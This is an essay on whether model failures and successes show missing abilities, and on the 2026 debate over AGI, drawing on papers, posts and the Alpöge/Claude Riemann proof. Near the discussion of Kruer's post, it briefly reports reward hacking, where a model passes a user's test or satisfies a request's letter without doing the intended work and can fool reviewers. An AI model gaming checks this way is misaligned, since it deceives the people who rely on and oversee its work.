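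Failures at easy tasks have also been a poor guide to what models would learn next. In 2022 Fortnow pointed out that machine learning seemed unable to multiply large numbers, and he thought AI was a long way from filling in and checking the proofs in his papers. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits he failed to imagine that AI would be finding the proofs itself within five years. His 2022 article had also mentioned combining machine learning with symbolic mathematical tools as a possible solution. Many of the AI proofs of 2026 came with code that a proof checker could verify.

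## When a failure shows that an ability is missing

When a model gets an easy question wrong, many people conclude that it can't really reason, and that its right answers must come from something else, such as memory. In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), the philosophers Grzankowski, Keeling and two colleagues set out this argument step by step and say people accept it too readily. Two of the four work at Google, which sells language models, but readers can check the reasoning.

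### The argument from failure

Grzankowski and colleagues imagine a student who does well on their tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests. Someone who understood arithmetic would pass both, so the tutor starts to suspect cheating, or that the student has memorised questions the tutor reuses. Applied to a model, the argument runs:

1. If a model has an ability, it should succeed at every type of task for which that ability is enough.
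2. The model fails at one of these tasks.
3. So we should be less confident that it has the ability, which no longer best explains its successes.

The conclusion only lowers our confidence that the model has the ability. The second step is the weak point, because hardly any task needs just one ability. Counting the r's in "strawberry", for example, takes spelling as well as counting. Grzankowski and colleagues compare miscounting them to a problem of perception. GPT-4o counted correctly once it had listed the letters, so its earlier wrong answer did not show that it couldn't count.

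### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, how the speaker uses it. A tired person who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar. Firestone (2020) applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, and asked which of their strange failures reflect a deep difference from people and which are superficial.

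Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. This differs from capability in the sense of succeeding on at least some attempts, because a model could have a competence and still fail every time if something always interfered.

Performance can mislead in both directions, since a student can pass a test by cheating or fail it from nerves despite knowing the material. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers testing models remember the first kind of error but forget the second. They treat this as a form of anthropocentric bias, which means judging models by human standards without good reason. They discuss three kinds of "auxiliary factor", which are things outside the ability being tested that can hide it.

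A model can have an ability and still fail a test of it because the task makes an extra demand. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested whether models know that "every child has studied" is grammatical and "every child have studied" is not. Asking a model which sentence was better often gave worse results than comparing the probabilities it assigned to the two, because the question also requires the model to judge grammar. Extra demands can also make comparisons with people unfair. In one study, people beat models at long nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as the people or better.

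Too little computation can also cause failures. The experimental model Huginn-0125 can refine its internal state many times before it produces a word. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few rounds it favoured "jars", and after more rounds "glow sticks". *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) reports a larger test, which used queues of 4 to 1,024 people. The prompt gave facts such as "Amy is in front of Bob" in random order and asked whether one person was in front of another. GPT-5.4 was right 77.1% of the time without reasoning and 99.9% with high reasoning effort.

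The last is interference inside the network. Researchers trained small transformers to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. The networks developed a general method, but answers they had memorised earlier interfered with it until further training removed them.

It is often hard to tell whether a factor of this kind affected a result. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that models could match people at puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then scrambled the alphabet. The models' scores fell, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models had no general ability to draw analogies. Webb's group replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which models do badly unless they can run code. People also have to count, but they can look back at the alphabet.

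We could explain away every failure like this, since anyone can defend an ability by naming an obstacle. The defence is convincing only if the model succeeds once the obstacle is gone, as it did in the glow stick example. If nobody has tried removing the obstacle, the defence is only a guess.

### How much a failure should count

Some invented numbers show why obstacles matter so much. Suppose we think it equally likely that a model has an ability and that it lacks it, and that a model without the ability would fail a certain question 90% of the time. After one failure, the probability that the ability is absent is

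P(absent | failure) = 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × f)

where f is how often a model that has the ability would fail anyway.

- If f is 10%, the probability rises from 50% to 90%.
- If f is 80%, because the question contains some obstacle, it rises only to 53%.

The same wrong answer is strong evidence in one case and very weak evidence in the other. Much of the disagreement over viral failures is about f, which a screenshot doesn't show.

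With f at 80%, a success would be stronger evidence than a failure. The model would succeed 20% of the time with the ability and 10% without it, so one success lowers the probability that the ability is missing from 50% to 33%. Ten independent failures would raise it from 50% to only about 76%. If all ten have the same cause, such as a format the model always misreads, they provide little more evidence than one.

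### Mistakes that people make

People also fail in strange and predictable ways. Grzankowski and colleagues give several examples:

- In the conjunction fallacy, people judge it more likely that two things are both true than that one of them is.
- After studying a list such as "bed, rest, tired, dream, wake", people often confidently remember seeing "sleep", which was not on it.
- Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people readily answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's.

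Psychologists take these errors as evidence of how people think, and nobody concludes that people can't reason. Models make a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says of the injured son, "that boy is my son". The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have given that answer even when the riddle was changed so that the mother died. Grzankowski and colleagues concede that people may be less prone to this error, but suggest that it has much the same cause as the Moses error, which is that a familiar question triggers a learned answer too quickly.

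A sceptic can reasonably reply that we have good reason to be more forgiving of people. If we start out 90% sure that an ability is present, even the more telling failure above, with f at 10%, only lowers our confidence to 50%. We have watched people reason all our lives, so a slip about Moses hardly changes our view of their ability. We have less evidence about any given model, and because model abilities are so uneven, a proof in number theory is little evidence that the model can follow a riddle. This justifies starting with less confidence in a model, but not always counting its failures while ignoring a person's.

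Claims about human ability also need checking. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner uses "anthropofabulation" to mean scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. One example is the claim that any human knows the answer to the car wash question, which Opper's survey contradicted.

### Potemkin understanding

The sceptic's best argument doesn't depend on any single failure. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) starts from an assumption behind exams, that people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will expose the mistake.

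A keystone is a minimal set of questions chosen so that anyone who misunderstands a concept in one of the ways people do will get at least one question wrong. A person who answers them all correctly has therefore understood the concept. But if a model can misunderstand the concept in ways that no person does, it can answer them all correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the same name.

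"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" opens with an example in which GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't. The paper measures how common this is by testing seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, the model also had to classify examples, write new ones and edit existing ones. It failed at about 28% of the classifications, where guessing would fail at 50%, and at 40% of the writing and editing tasks.

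Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification rate so that 1 would mean guessing, which gave the published figure of 0.55. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that doubling inflates the numbers. But the post also halves the rates for writing and editing, which had not been doubled, so its figures for those two are too low.

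The post's other objections are better. Students do memorise definitions that they can't apply, so a correct definition is not reliable evidence of understanding even in people. The study also has no human scores. Mancoridis and colleagues answer that people who understood the concepts would not make the models' mistakes, but they did not test this. Some of their tasks also take more than understanding, since many people can explain what a Shakespearean sonnet is but could not write one.

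Still, the post's author doubts that people would fail as often as the models did, which seems right for classification, the task that takes the least extra skill. It also isn't clear that more computation would help. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model in this part of the study, did slightly better than DeepSeek-V3 at classifying, about the same at writing and worse at editing.

Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to judge their own examples in a separate conversation. GPT-4o disagreed with itself 32% of the time, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, less than 2%. They read this as a sign of conflicting ideas about the same concept. But the model could also have a sound idea and fail to apply it, as when GPT-4o recognised that its own rhymes were bad. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) found the same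 pattern in logic, where models often wrote proofs containing steps that they rejected when shown them alone.

Whether that counts as a missing ability depends on how the ability is defined, which Grzankowski and colleagues call the specificity problem. GPT-4o understood rhyme if understanding means recognising one, but not, or not reliably, if it includes using rhyme while writing. The experiment can't show which meaning is right, but the point about exams holds for both. A good definition is strong evidence that a person understands a concept, because few people could give one without understanding it. It is much weaker evidence for a model trained on thousands of definitions.

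### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A success can mislead in the same way as a failure. Suppose a model with an ability would answer correctly 90% of the time, and a model without it would still answer correctly 80% of the time by using a habit or shortcut. If the ability was 50% likely to be present beforehand, one right answer raises that probability only to 53%. The caution that helped some models with the car wash question is one such habit. The queue puzzles allow a shortcut. Jiang and Zhai always asked about the two people at the ends, so a model can answer from a single fact about one of them without working out the order of the rest.

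Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026) describes several reasons to doubt that a model's written reasoning shows which method it used. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct reasoning steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal task did not get worse. In a 2024 study, strings of dots worked in place of readable steps. Another group found that 30% to 60% of the steps written by leading open models had minimal effect on their answers to maths questions.

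Kambhampati suspects that models do something between matching patterns and reasoning, which he calls "approximate retrieval", and that the written steps only help them retrieve the right material. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects this kind of criticism. He told Quanta Magazine that Apple's puzzle results came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have it. He has an interest in saying so, but the critics also accept that findings about small open models may not apply to the newest ones.

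Even if the written steps are a poor record of what the network does, it may be reasoning in some other way. Millière and Rathkopf warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a method unlike ours can't amount to a real ability. They would say that a model can't add if it only looks up memorised sums, but that it can if it uses a general method, however strange, because that method also works on new sums.

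The model's method matters more when nobody can check the result. A proof that passes a proof checker is correct no matter how the model found it. Nobody can check moral advice like that, so a user has to rely on the model having responded to the right facts.

### Failures that would be strong evidence

In the earlier calculation, a failure is strong evidence that the ability is missing when f is small, so a tester has to rule out other reasons for failing. Nezhurina and colleagues did this well for the question about Alice's family by using control questions to rule out trouble with arithmetic or the wording about families.

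The pattern of a model's successes can also help show whether an ability is missing. GPT-4 could decode only the shift ciphers that are most common online, and no problem with the format would stop it from decoding a shift of two places but not shifts of one and three. This is about the best evidence behaviour can provide that GPT-4 had no general method for shifting letters when it answered without written steps. It is not evidence that GPT-4 lacked "reasoning", which is a much broader claim.

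Failures that follow a change of vocabulary are easier to mistake for a missing ability. When Jiang and Zhai replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right", GPT-4.1's accuracy on the same queues fell from 93.1% to 70.9%. It answered "yes" 78% of the time, although "yes" was correct only half the time. So at least 28% of its answers were a wrong "yes", which accounts for nearly all of its errors. The first score shows that the model could apply the rule, but the new words brought out a bias towards "yes".

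Jiang and Zhai propose a stricter standard, under which a model has a competence only if it is right on every size of problem and every equivalent wording. With 1,024 people in the queue, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original questions correctly, but got both of two equivalent versions right only 56.8% of the time. The standard is a good test of reliability but too strict as a definition of competence. A person who had to read 1,023 shuffled sentences would sometimes make mistakes, and Chomsky's distinction allows for such mistakes. Jiang and Zhai themselves say that a failure on their test does not identify its cause.

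Researchers can get closer to the cause of a failure by separating the parts of a task. Arkoudas and Batzoglou built a proof checker that ignores small departures from the required notation and finds the first real error. Using it, they found that leading models often had a good strategy for a proof but failed to carry it out correctly. Looking inside the network can also help, as it did with multiplication, though Millière and Rathkopf caution that a pattern researchers find there may contribute little to the network's behaviour.

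By these standards, the car wash error is poor evidence that models lack the relevant facts, since models usually knew such facts in similar tests by Wu and colleagues. There is much better evidence that many models could not reliably use such a fact unless someone pointed it out, because the failures recurred across scenarios that people found clear, and simple instructions to think harder mostly did not remove them.

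## What researchers conclude about general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with roughly the breadth and level of human cognitive ability, though definitions differ. People who argue about whether language models have it often run three claims together:

- today's models are not AGI
- the method behind them, which starts by training a large network to predict text, cannot lead to AGI
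- the models are not intelligent at all

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another. For example, a critic might think that models fall short of AGI today but that more of the same training will be enough to reach it.

Failures at everyday questions and moral judgement are mostly evidence about whether today's models are AGI. If AGI has to be about as dependable as an educated adult, a model that changes its moral verdict when someone moves the instructions within the prompt falls short. These failures are weaker evidence about whether the current method of building models can lead to AGI, because developers have already removed many of them with more training, written reasoning and tools. To show that the method can't produce AGI, a critic would need a failure whose cause none of these can remove. Hardly any single error shows that a model has no intelligence, since people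 make absurd mistakes too.

### The argument that AGI is already here

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) reject all three claims in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February. Two of the four authors are philosophers.

Some researchers start from a common informal definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. They don't require it to work the way a brain does, or to meet standards that no person meets, such as never being wrong or mastering every field. They think behaviour should count as evidence of understanding in machines because we already judge other people's understanding that way.

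In February, Chen and colleagues argued that models had reached the lower two of three levels of evidence for general intelligence. Johnson describes these levels in an article for the University of California. The lowest is ordinary conversation. In one Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass as a person in a text chat, people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they did the real people. The middle level is expert work, such as earning gold-medal scores at olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which few people ever achieve.

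They answer the objection about hallucination by pointing out that people also have false memories and biases, and often state them confidently. In Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion among philosophers, Elisa Freschi replies that models make completely different mistakes from people. Another commenter adds that a professor can tell you roughly where their own answers may be wrong, but a model can't. Tests of factual knowledge support this more for some models than for others. GPT-6.2 Astra often gave a wrong answer when it should have given none, but Gemini 4 Argon rarely did.

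The reply that people make mistakes too works well against the claim that models have no intelligence. It is less convincing to someone who thinks AGI must be reliable, because it doesn't show that models make as few mistakes as people or that the models' mistakes are predictable.

Chen and colleagues also consider the objection that models need far more examples than children do. They reply that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year. The gap between a child and a model is much larger than tenfold, since an ordinary person would need thousands of years to read a model's training text. Their reply holds for skills a model already has, but if general intelligence includes learning unfamiliar skills quickly, the objection still counts.

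Critics say models have no goals of their own. Chen and colleagues respond by comparing the models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a source of accurate answers that speaks only when asked. Will Conner objected on Daily Nous that general intelligence may well require forming new goals in new situations, and that the oracle example gives no reason to think otherwise. Daniel Story noticed a shift in how Chen and colleagues define AGI. They define it by what people can do, but when critics bring up tasks that need a body, Chen and colleagues call the demand for such tasks biased towards humans. Story says an alien who could only talk by radio might be intelligent but would not be AGI by their definition.

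### Whether behaviour can settle the question

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, objects to relying on behaviour at all. He argues that good answers alone don't prove intelligence, and that it is fair to consider how a system came to produce them. In a comment that also appeared in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), he imagines a table that lists a good reply to every possible message. Nobody would call the table intelligent. Maudlin accepts that it is impossible to build. Even for 100-character messages that use only 26 letters and a space, it would need 27¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10¹⁴³, far more than the number of atoms in the visible universe.

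The logic is sound, but the table succeeds only because it stores every answer. A real model is much too small to do that, so it needs a more general method for handling new questions. Maudlin replies that language models prove that an unintelligent system can be small, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

The philosopher Edward Feser (2026) goes further in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*. He calls the definition circular, because a "cognitive" task usually means one that takes intelligence. He adds that it also covers imitations, as defining gold as a yellow metal would cover pyrite. For Feser, intelligence is the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. He compares AI to stage magic. However good the trick is, we know it isn't real magic because we know what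 kind of method the magician uses. In his view, software responds to the physical form of words and not to their meaning, so better output is only a better imitation of intelligence.

Feser's argument depends on whether a process that responds only to form can ever amount to understanding, not on how often models fail. He thinks some of their errors expose a lack of understanding, but by his argument a model that made no errors would still be an imitation. The Riemann proof therefore can't weaken his case, and the car wash question adds little to it. A reader of his blog asked how people come to understand language, since they too learn it from sounds, marks and other people's behaviour.

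In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that the human mind is a black box but a language model is not. Engineers know they trained it to predict tokens, and he considers this a sufficient explanation of its behaviour. The explanation is incomplete, because knowing that training rewarded good predictions doesn't tell us how a network adds two numbers, just as knowing that evolution rewarded survival doesn't tell us how people do it. Leon Bergen, one of the four who wrote the *Nature* comment, says "we do not understand why we were successful".

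*Turing cycles*, a philosopher's blog post, describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities and questions whether there is a single thing to detect. On this view, the answer to the *Nature* question may be yes in one sense and no in another, which fits the uneven test results better than a plain yes or no.

### Attempts to define and score AGI

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accuse Chen and colleagues of lowering the bar. They say that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. One definition they cite, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter in 2007, gives an agent the score

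Υ = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ)

where the sum covers every possible environment μ that a program can describe, V(μ) is the reward the agent can expect there, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest such program. Simple environments count for more. One whose description is 10 bits longer counts 1/1,024 as much. No program can calculate K in general, so the formula explains what generality might mean, but nobody can use it to score a model exactly.

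Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while models tended to give a confident rating anyway. This is better evidence against AGI than a list of silly answers, because it compares models with people on the same task.

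Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to make AGI measurable in 2025. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) gives their definition, an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. They took ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists use to classify human abilities, and made each worth up to 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. For maths, GPT-4 got 4% out of 10% and GPT-5 got the full 10%, but both got nothing for storing new long-term memories.

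The total is easy to misread because every ability has the same weight. A model could score 90% and still retain nothing from one day to the next, an impairment that would leave a person unable to do most jobs. The scores also describe models from 2023 and 2025, not those of late 2026.

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill rather than intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data. His ARC-AGI tests therefore use problems meant to be new to the test-taker. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, in which a model must work out the rules and the goal. According to a post by the test's organisers, reproduced in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 63% in September 2026. It scored 99% with a new harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and beat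 human performance on 96% of the levels.

The 36-point difference means the model and the software together earned the higher score. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models can only repeat skills they practised in training. The organisers found that GPT-6 Astra wrote itself compact notes on the state of each game and what the controls did. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of LLMs, called this impressive but doesn't accept it as proof of AGI, because nobody yet knows how well the ability carries over to open-ended tasks.

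### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is that all the "non-trivial" zeros of a certain function lie on one line, which determines how evenly the primes are spread. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to solve the problem but had proved that at least 67.2% of these zeros are on the line, up from the previous record of 41.6%. Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work. TechSpot reports that people gave it no detailed mathematical guidance, mostly encouragement such as "keep going".

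The proof in November took another route. By Alpöge's account, it descends from a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler relative of the problem. Stepanov's method limits the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial that is zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats. If it has a zero repeated m times at each of N solutions, then

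N × m ≤ D, so N ≤ D/m.

With D = 1,000, there could be 1,000 solutions if no zeros repeat, but at most 50 if each zero repeats 20 times. The repeats make the method powerful, but they are hard to imitate with whole numbers, because mathematicians detect repeats by differentiating, and whole numbers have no obvious derivative.

Alpöge had found a way to combine two ideas in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the matching situation in the real problem. Claude then suggested imitating the repeats with a long chain of operations called theta lifts. For a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain has about √X links, or 1,000 when X is a million. Alpöge writes that this suggestion would make mathematicians fall out of their chairs. The work took about six weeks, from 6 October, when OpenAI published a result he built on, to 16 November.

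Written out in full, the argument would run to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge admits that he has not mastered much of the mathematics in it. He therefore released only the computer code for the proof, in the language Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities checked four things:

- Experts had already examined the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
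- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found that the results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

On the day of the announcement, Aaronson warned that past bugs in Lean had allowed proofs that 0 = 1. The communities' checks addressed this worry because two of the checkers have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. The checks also ran on an exported copy, so any malicious code hidden in the original files could not affect them.

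The theorem is proved, but people don't yet understand the proof well. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI programs, still relies on 13 statements that it does not prove. That may change fairly quickly, because a 76,000-line version of the proof, less than 1/200 the length of the original, appeared on 25 November.

### Whether success in mathematics carries over

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it shows AGI has arrived. He argues that Claude needed extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician, which AGI would not have needed. He also points out that the work relied on Lean and on Mathlib, which contains over two million lines of mathematics that people wrote over years, and that medicine and business have nothing like it. He compares the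 proof to IBM's Deep Blue defeating the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which led to little outside chess.

His point about guidance is his weakest. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, published in October 2026, Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found, with no human input, the core of an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in less than exponential time. 3-SAT is one of the k-SAT logic problems, and most experts had thought such an algorithm impossible. The account is Anthropic's own, and people decided which problem was worth solving, but a model can evidently do work of this quality without a mathematician guiding it. Needing a guide is also a strange test of general intelligence, since almost nobody could have proved the Riemann hypothesis with the same help.

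Marcus's point about checking is stronger, and the 3-SAT result doesn't answer it, because people can check an algorithm as exactly as a proof. He had raised a related problem in October, when OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) complained that the company had not disclosed its procedure or its failure rate, so nobody could tell whether the system would be any good outside mathematics. Some of this information soon appeared in *New Math from OpenAI*, a post that Mowshowitz (2026) later followed up in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The earlier post reported that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and had solved or made progress on 372, or roughly 9%. How the company trained the model is still largely unknown.

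Kruer's *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes* explains more fully why mathematics might be a special case. It responds to a September 2026 result about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A mathematician quoted by Scientific American also compared that result to Deep Blue, but meant that it marked a turning point.

Kruer points out that a theorem is already an exact specification, and Lean can check whether a proof meets it, but most work has only a vague specification. A model can then satisfy the letter of a request, or pass the user's test, without doing what the user wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Kruer sees two remedies, and both take a lot of work. Someone can write an exact specification, but he estimates that in chip design this and the related checking already take about three engineers for every designer. Or people can review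 the output, but this is slow and reviewers can be fooled. He expects models to remain like brilliant interns who need supervision.

Much of the evidence from ordinary tasks fits this. The car wash question is hard for models because it leaves out the condition that matters, and Claude's shop lost money until Anthropic added required checks. But Kruer overstates the case when he writes that small changes to a familiar task cause "outright failure". The best models on Humanity's First Exam usually answered every variant of a question correctly on every attempt. OpenAI's agents also finished nearly half of their two-to-four-hour tasks without help, even though researchers rarely write exact specifications for such requests.

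Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, largely agrees with Marcus and Kruer about where the method works. He says, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, that it should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". But he thinks this includes AI research. If he is right, progress in checkable fields could produce models that are better in all the other fields too, and the limits that Kruer describes would be temporary. Those limits could last much longer if useful AI research depends heavily on judgement that nobody can test.

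### Yann LeCun's case for learning from the physical world

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun considers language models a dead end and left Meta to build "world models" at his own company, AMI. World models learn to predict what will happen in the physical world, including the results of their own actions. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese report of his October talk in Seoul, says he accepts that language models excel at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable. But he said that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours, and no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

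He supports this with a calculation, which 杨 (2026), in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, sets out. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, which comes to 60 to 90 terabytes. LeCun rounds this to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes per second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 MB ≈ 115 terabytes.

A small child has seen as much data as the largest models have read, and LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

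The two quantities are similar, so the argument depends on visual data containing information that text lacks. That is plausible for driving or folding laundry. It is less clear for general intelligence, because people who are blind from birth receive none of those 115 terabytes and reason as well as anyone else, though they have touch, hearing and a body to act with. Leading models are also no longer trained on text alone. Their difficulty counting objects in pictures fits LeCun's view, but GPT-6.2 Astra's success with the same pictures suggests that developers can reduce this weakness without giving up language models. LeCun's company is pursuing the alternative, so his interest is commercial as well as scientific.

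### A proof that learning human-like AI is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues say they have proved mathematically that creating systems with human-like cognition is computationally intractable. They also say that any AI built in the near future is at best a "decoy".

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer with perfect data, who can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and how people behave in them. Her learning method has to find a program of limited size that behaves appropriately in new situations noticeably more often than chance, whenever such a program exists. They prove that a method that could always do this in a reasonable (polynomial) time could also quickly solve a large class of hard problems known as NP-hard. Computer scientists believe that no such method exists. The 3-SAT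 algorithm doesn't contradict that belief, because its running time is less than exponential but still not polynomial.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), by Michael Guerzhoy, identifies a gap in the proof that machine learning cannot produce AGI. The proof covers learning methods that must work for any pattern of situations and behaviour that a computer could generate efficiently. Human behaviour is one particular pattern, and it may be much easier to learn than the worst case. Similarly, no method can quickly open every lock with a 20-digit code, but a lock set to 20 zeros is easy to open. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and take into account that real networks learn some patterns more easily than others.

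This objection seems decisive against the claimed proof that AGI through learning is intractable. It doesn't show that human behaviour is easy to learn, and Guerzhoy doesn't say that it is.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) defends the stronger view that AGI is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the kind of system that would produce it. But even if nobody can model a brain accurately, a machine might reach the same abilities in another way, as aeroplanes fly without copying birds.

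### What researchers expected and what happened

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed researchers for its March 2025 report on the future of the field. Of the respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They could still have expected AGI soon by other means, because the question was only about scaling. It is also unclear what counted as a current approach, since reasoning models were only months old and some researchers may have seen them as a new idea rather than more scaling. The survey took place well before the proofs of 2026, so the figure is a poor guide to what researchers think now.

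Specific predictions are easier to check. In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text contains an explanation that an object resting on a table moves when you push the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this from text. By 2023 chatbots could explain it correctly. His example may have been in their training text by then, but models also correctly answer many similar questions that aren't well known.

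Forecasters badly misjudged when a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be announced. Mowshowitz reports that forecasters on Metaculus still expected a proof in the 2040s in July 2026, and in about 2035 just before the announcement. Some had probably not updated their numbers, so the real expectation may have been somewhat earlier. Claude did no better, giving a 0.05% chance of a proof within 40 days. In June, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) had reported that the best model solved six of ten new research problems and fell short of top mathematicians. This was accurate but a poor guide to what would happen five months later.

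After Claude's partial result in August, the mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from those approaches to the Riemann hypothesis itself. The eventual proof used different methods, so it doesn't contradict his statement.

Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains about sceptics who say "wake me up when" AI does some new thing, then choose another once it has. *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), a page of extracts, quotes Chen and colleagues making the same complaint. They call hypotheses that are narrowed after each AI success "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". Changing the test is sometimes reasonable, because many people once thought that chess required general intelligence, and Deep Blue showed that it didn't. But if sceptics never say in advance what would count as AGI, no result can show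 that they are wrong.

Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that methods with exact checking would help mathematics more than other fields, and so far he seems to be right. At the end of that year, he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about ten tasks that AI might do by the end of 2027. They include writing legal briefs without invented cases and turning any written mathematical proof into code that a computer can check. In September 2026, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had done any of the ten.
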